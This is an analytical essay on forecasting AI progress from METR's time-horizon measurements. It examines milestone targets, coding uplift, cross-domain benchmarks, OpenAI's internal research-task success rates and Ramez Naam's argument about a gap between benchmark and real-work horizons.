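Time horizons on METR's tasks doubled faster after 2024 than before, regardless of how much capability a doubling represents. The broader argument doesn't show that AI is progressing steadily, only that inferring a similar speedup in general capability requires an assumption about how capability relates to horizons.

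### Milestones instead of units

The best reply is that a forecast doesn't need meaningful units. Water boiling under the same conditions always reaches the same mark on a thermometer, even if the marks are unevenly spaced. If a superhuman coder becomes possible at a certain time horizon, a forecaster needs only the date when the trend reaches that horizon. Taking the logarithm or square root of the horizon changes the curve and the target together, so the curve still reaches the target on the same date.

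This answers the objection about units, provided the forecaster knows the target. Lewis accepts the method in principle but objects that the argument then depends entirely on the target, which nobody can check until AI reaches it. Nobody has yet seen a superhuman coder in the way that people have seen water boil.

In Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, Jurkovic's 80% range for the target starts at 16 hours and Lifland's ends at 1,200 work-years, which is 150,000 times as long, or 17 doublings. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the trend takes more than six years to get from one to the other. If each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, it takes 20 months, so the assumed ratio makes the disagreement look much less important than it is.

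Much of Lifland's uncertainty comes from converting his six-month estimate for real coding work to METR's tasks. His range for real work was one week to 12 years, and the conversion multiplied the bottom by about four, the median by 20 and the top by 100. He thought gaps that large between METR's tasks and real work were plausible, although some of METR's scoring rules are harsher than real work, which would lower the target. By Lifland's numbers, Lewis's second link, from the tested skill to the capability people care about, is uncertain by a factor of at least 25.

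The target has also moved. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues announced that he had cut his time-horizon requirement from three years to one, which brings the date forward by about six months at his estimated doubling time of four months. Opus 4.6 gave him good reason to reconsider, but this means his impression of the model changed the target used to interpret its score. By August, the AI Futures Project said it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. If none does, the reply fails for time horizons, because the trend has no target to reach.

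The reply works better for coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kwa argued in a February note for METR (2026) that rough estimates of uplift could give much tighter forecasts than time horizons. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so uplift minus one has a natural zero. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Reaching 20 would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. A target of 32, the figure in the full AI Futures Model, would add less than four months.

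But present uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound was 1.04, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April survey. If everything else stays the same, the automated coder is 44 months away using the first figure and 13 months away using the second. Uplift gives the forecast a clearer target than time horizons do, but its starting value is harder to measure.

The choice of scale also matters for extending the trend. Suppose uplift is 2 and uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift itself is then growing at a rate that would double it in ten months. Extending that growth instead gives 33 months until uplift reaches 20, a year longer than Kokotajlo's method, even though both forecasts start from the same level and speed of progress and have the same target.

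The AI Futures Project also tried a third measure, the revenue of the leading AI company, and all three gave similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo takes this as some reason for confidence. The dates could agree because each measure has a stable relation to the milestone, or because the same few people guessed all three targets with a date already in mind. They tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's prediction before he set his uplift estimates.

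## Whether the trend holds on other tasks and in real work

A forecaster who applies METR's trend to other work may be claiming that time horizons there are as long as on METR's software tasks, that they double equally fast, or that their doubling times shrink by the same ratio. Any of these claims can be true without the others. For example, horizons in office work could be fifty times shorter than in programming and still double every four months.

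### What each difference does to a forecast

The earlier example started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, with a first doubling of 4.5 months and a ratio of 0.9. The next table changes the assumptions for real work and counts the months from March 2025 until its horizon reaches each target:

| Real work compared with METR's tasks | One work-month | Ten work-years |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 28 months | 37 months |
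| Horizon 33 times shorter | 35 months | 40 months |
| Same curve, two years later | 52 months | 61 months |
| Every doubling takes twice as long | 57 months | 74 months |
| Doubling times stay constant | 42 months | 73 months |
| Horizon 33 times shorter and doubling times constant | 65 months | 96 months |

The author and investor Ramez Naam finds a 33-fold gap between benchmark-based estimates and real work at OpenAI, which equals about five doublings. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the gap delays any target by almost 23 months. If each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, the gap delays a horizon of one work-month by seven months but a horizon of ten work-years by just over three months, because later doublings are shorter. The date of the singularity doesn't change, since an infinite horizon divided by 33 is still infinite.

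A forecaster who is sure that the ratio also applies to real work can therefore almost ignore a large gap in level. A longer doubling time affects the forecast more because it proportionally lengthens the time to every milestone. Most of the evidence from outside METR's suite concerns the level, some concerns the doubling time, and hardly any concerns the ratio.

### Nine benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) makes the broadest comparison, covering nine existing benchmarks. The researchers estimated how long people need to answer the questions, then calculated the time horizon that best fit each model's published scores. Where a benchmark published only one overall score per model, they assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as on METR's own tasks.

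| Kind of task | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | Not comparable (METR used the time between failures) | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

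METR's software tasks were near the middle of the range, with a horizon of about 100 minutes and a doubling time of about four months. This is good evidence that the fast growth isn't specific to the tasks METR chose.

The levels clearly differ, however. Computer use was about two years behind the first group. This matches the gap in horizons, which were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use, a difference that takes 21 to 27 months to close at four months per doubling. Clumsy tools may explain some of the lag. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But agents also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's structure as text.

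Doubling times differ too. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows by a factor of about 33,000, while one that doubles every 20 months grows by a factor of eight. Self-driving had the longest doubling time in the comparison and was the only measure that came from real use, which is worrying for a forecaster. But it is only one case, and driving has little in common with office work.

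The comparison hardly tests whether doubling times shrink by a constant ratio. METR found growth that was exponential or slightly faster in every domain, with no clear slowdown in any. But it calculated each doubling time as an average over most of a benchmark's range, which can't show whether successive doublings got shorter. The estimates of how long tasks take humans are also rough. For a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics contest, Kwa estimated how a contestant should divide 180 minutes between 15 questions. For another mathematics benchmark, he timed his own attempts. METR warns that the trend is fairly sensitive to such estimates.

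For some work, the length of a task hardly predicts its difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but the number means little, because a question about a long video doesn't necessarily take more steps to answer. The success of OpenAI's o1 on freelance programming jobs also didn't depend significantly on what the jobs paid. Forecasters can still track success rates on such work, but they have no time horizon to extrapolate.

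METR expects AI to do better on benchmarks in general than on real tasks. Benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on, and designers may choose to test skills that are about to improve. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, require skills that the nine benchmarks mostly leave out. METR says it doesn't know whether the gap between benchmarks and real tasks is a constant factor or a difference in the rate of progress. In the table of forecasts, a constant factor of 33 delays the date for work-month tasks by seven months, and halving the rate of progress delays it by 28 months.

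Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to other kinds of work. WeirdML, the only measure that showed no acceleration, is weak evidence for this because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

Doubling times also depend on the conditions of the test. A study published in June 2026 measured time horizons for models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. These horizons doubled in about a year, with a range of 246 to 387 days across categories of task. That is roughly two to three and a half times the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues found for agents on METR's suites. Companies let their models reason, so progress on real work should be faster than this. But the result suggests that written reasoning and tools account for much of the fast growth, and that tasks on which they help less may have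 longer doubling times.

An exponential fitted the June results better than a hyperbola did. Like Kwa and colleagues' comparison, this one did not test a ratio of 0.9.

### Work that a program cannot score

Much paid work has no automatic test. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. METR's tasks are scored automatically, which leaves less room for value judgements. The agent never has to coordinate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require it to conserve a limited resource, and few penalise mistakes. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from METR's graph about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

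If the differences between test tasks and real work lower AI's time horizon by a stable factor, the trend still applies to real work, but AI reaches each horizon later. Nobody has shown that the factor is stable, and the available studies mostly measure the drop at a single point in time.

METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks in its original study, and that in later work their performance fell substantially when METR judged the output as a whole instead of scoring it with a program. On SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models repair real software, human maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests, for poor code quality or for ignoring a project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

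Such a drop doesn't shorten every horizon by the same factor. If maintainers reject half of the passing changes regardless of task length, even a model that passes every test gets only half of its work accepted, so its 50% horizon shrinks to almost nothing and it has no 80% horizon. Its horizons could lengthen only if maintainers accepted more of its passing code, which a benchmark that scores only the tests can't measure.

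Kinniment and colleagues' report of November 2026 included tasks that rely more on the kind of judgement AI research requires. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a similar test of conceptual reasoning in September to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

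METR now rates Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models were "clearly below the bar" a year ago. But ratings like these only rank models. They have no unit that could double, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time or the ratio by which doubling times shrink. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, adds that METR has few judgement tasks and that most of the human completion times in its new suite are estimates.

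The gap matters for forecasts of automated research because, as METR argues, the date probably depends on the last skills AI acquires. If research needs both code and good judgement, a curve for coding can reach infinity before research is automated. OpenAI reports that high-level planning was still a minimal share of what coding agents produced at the company in August. Staff who worked on post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas in the company's latest models. One pre-training researcher, quoted in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, still felt better than AI at choosing ideas but was not at all sure that this would last.

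### What agents do at OpenAI

METR (2026) warned in July that benchmarks for AI research often don't resemble research at the frontier, and that most of them have either no human baseline or only a human score after 8 or 40 hours. Companies can avoid this problem by recording how well agents do on the work that staff give them.

The rise in success that OpenAI reported between March and October, from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour research tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour ones, conceals large differences between kinds of work:

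| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Success rates differ less between broader categories. Between August and October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The lowest figures in the table are for software work, so the difference between programming and other work doesn't fully explain the gap between METR's tasks and OpenAI's.

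These numbers come from a different method than METR's. OpenAI's September report says it used an AI agent to classify the outcome of each task, with an estimate of how long a person would have needed. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably removes some of the work that is hardest to judge. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months to July.

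Human help may explain how the same report could announce an automated "research intern" that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defines the intern as working under human direction. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, meaning that it could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It also reports that none of the tasks Anthropic measured ran without people.

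People also choose what to delegate, and OpenAI warns that changes in those choices may explain part of the increase. Suppose half of the tasks are monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and half are writing code to run models, where they succeed 25% of the time. The average success rate is 52%. If monitoring grows to 70% of the tasks, the average rises to 63% with no improvement in the agents. Something like this may have happened, because OpenAI found that technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates, grew notably between January and August. But it also found that staff were delegating more high-level work, which would hide some of the improvement, so the net effect of these changes could have been to raise or lower the average.

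The published rates are enough for a rough estimate of OpenAI's time horizons. Treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints, and fit METR's curve through both points for each month:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The two horizons grew at very different speeds because the curve became flatter. In March, the odds of success halved when task length doubled. In October, they fell by only 37%. As with Claude Opus 4.5, agents got much better at long tasks that they usually fail, which held back the 80% horizon. (The doubling time of roughly four months calculated earlier from the same data assumed that the steepness hadn't changed.)

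If both trends continue, the 50% horizon reaches one work-month in 2029 and the 80% horizon in 2041. However, the 80% estimate is very sensitive to the March rate for the longer tasks. If that rate had been 14% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would have doubled in about eight months instead of 19. If it had been 12%, the 80% horizon would have shrunk slightly. In both cases, the 50% doubling time stays between about four and six months. OpenAI's data on shorter tasks would give a better estimate of the 80% horizon than this extrapolation does.

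### Naam's comparison

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* makes the strongest case that forecasts built on METR's tasks are misleading. Naam combines OpenAI's data with a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. At 80% success, he finds horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, or about nine hours and six hours. He also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts did. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can test the length of the horizon but not its growth.

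Naam accepts that a constant gap wouldn't prevent fast progress, since even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. His case against the forecasts therefore depends mostly on the gap growing.

#### From index points to hours

Naam derives the benchmark-based estimates from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from measurements of time horizons. By a rule of thumb, about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so a model that scores d points above a measured model has an estimated horizon 2^(d/5) times as long. At OpenAI's recent pace of 16.4 points a year, the horizon doubles every 3.7 months, and at the whole field's pace of 14 points a year, it doubles every 4.3 months.

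An index covers more subjects than METR's suite and still works when METR's tasks have become too easy. But converting its scores into hours assumes the relationship that a forecaster would want to test. If each doubling of the horizon takes five points, steady progress on the index always gives a ratio of exactly 1. If the first doubling takes five points and each later one takes 10% fewer than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 points, or about three years at OpenAI's pace. With a fixed five points per doubling, the same 50 points would multiply the horizon by about 1,000. The index scores are identical in both cases, so only independent measurements of long horizons could show which conversion is right.

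Individual models also depart from the rule. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus notes that Claude Mythos Preview was not far off the index's trend, although its time horizon was a large jump. Naam reproduces Todd's estimate, based on Anthropic's internal index, that the most powerful models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This is several times what Naam's ratios imply for OpenAI and Google.

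But the conversion can't explain most of the gap. METR measured Mythos Preview's 80% horizon directly at about four hours, which is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 27 times his figure for Google.

#### People who know the project

A better explanation is that the hours mean different things. On METR's own code, the experts it timed took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the project. If the companies' estimates describe what a task would take their own researchers, a nine-hour task on METR's scale may be less than an hour of work at OpenAI. Naam mentions a factor of up to ten and points out that his gaps are larger. Dividing by each possible factor leaves:

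| METR's experts take | Gap at OpenAI | Gap at Google |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times as long | 7-fold | 8-fold |
| 10 times as long | 3.3-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 18 times as long | 1.8-fold | 2.3-fold |

A 3.3-fold gap is less than two doublings, or about six months of progress at METR's latest pace. Part of Naam's 33-fold gap is therefore probably a difference between experienced and inexperienced people, which is little evidence of how well AI handles real work. Naam acknowledges that the AI 2027 forecasters had already allowed for this difference.

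#### Why 80% is a demanding level

Faulty requests affect the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. If 10% of the tasks staff assign are impossible, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve as steep as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, that halves the 80% horizon and shortens the 50% horizon by only a fifth. If 20% are impossible, even a perfect agent has no 80% horizon beyond zero. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for broken tools. He says the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much, but the 16-minute estimate depends on how many requests he assumes were faulty.

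*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that using a fixed success level at every task length probably understates progress towards human performance, because people don't always succeed either. If researchers get what they wanted from only 70% of their own four-hour tasks, an AI exactly as good as they are has an 80% horizon well below four hours.

At 50% success, the gap looks smaller. Faisal reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish METR tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, it is about 18 times the 2.2 hours estimated above for OpenAI's research tasks. The top of METR's range for unfamiliar experts would explain the whole gap, while the bottom would leave a less than fourfold gap. The 50% results are therefore compatible with time horizons on real work following METR's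 trend but staying shorter by a constant factor.

Agents have done better on some real projects than a naive reading of their METR time horizons would imply. Cotra points to agents that wrote a browser or a compiler, or adapted a large game to another system. The results were imperfect, but each project would take a person weeks or months. In METR's own suite, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably. The browser, compiler and game projects were all very well specified, whereas Lee observes that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, goals may change, and people might disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well.

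#### Whether the gap is growing

None of these explanations accounts for a widening gap, unless the share of faulty requests or how well staff knew their projects also changed. According to Faisal, Naam's gap has roughly tripled since June. If it tripled by October and OpenAI's real horizon didn't shrink, the forecasts must have at least tripled in four months, doubling every two and a half months or faster. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months, so some of the widening must come from forecasts that rose faster than METR's trend, perhaps because a strong new model raised the index all at once.

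The choice of an 80% success rate probably contributes too. On METR's tasks, the 50% and 80% horizons have mostly grown at similar rates. A commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year* asks why recent models depart from this pattern, and the results on OpenAI's research tasks seem to depart from it too. If agents keep improving mainly on tasks they usually fail, Naam is right that dependable automation will take longer than the headline trend suggests. If the curve of success rate against task length stops flattening, the 80% horizon will start growing as fast as the 50% one.

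The gap between benchmark and real-work horizons can also widen when real work follows the same curve later. Suppose both curves have a ratio of 0.9 and real work is two years behind, as computer use was in 2025. In the standard example, the benchmark horizon is 150 times as long as the real one after 24 months and about 5,200 times as long after 36, because the benchmark curve is already steep by then. A forecaster who expects doubling times to shrink should therefore expect such a gap to grow.

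Four months of data is too little to distinguish a late start from permanently slower growth. Testing for a constant ratio requires at least three successive doublings. If each took five months, OpenAI's 50% horizon would complete its third doubling since March 2026 in mid-2027.
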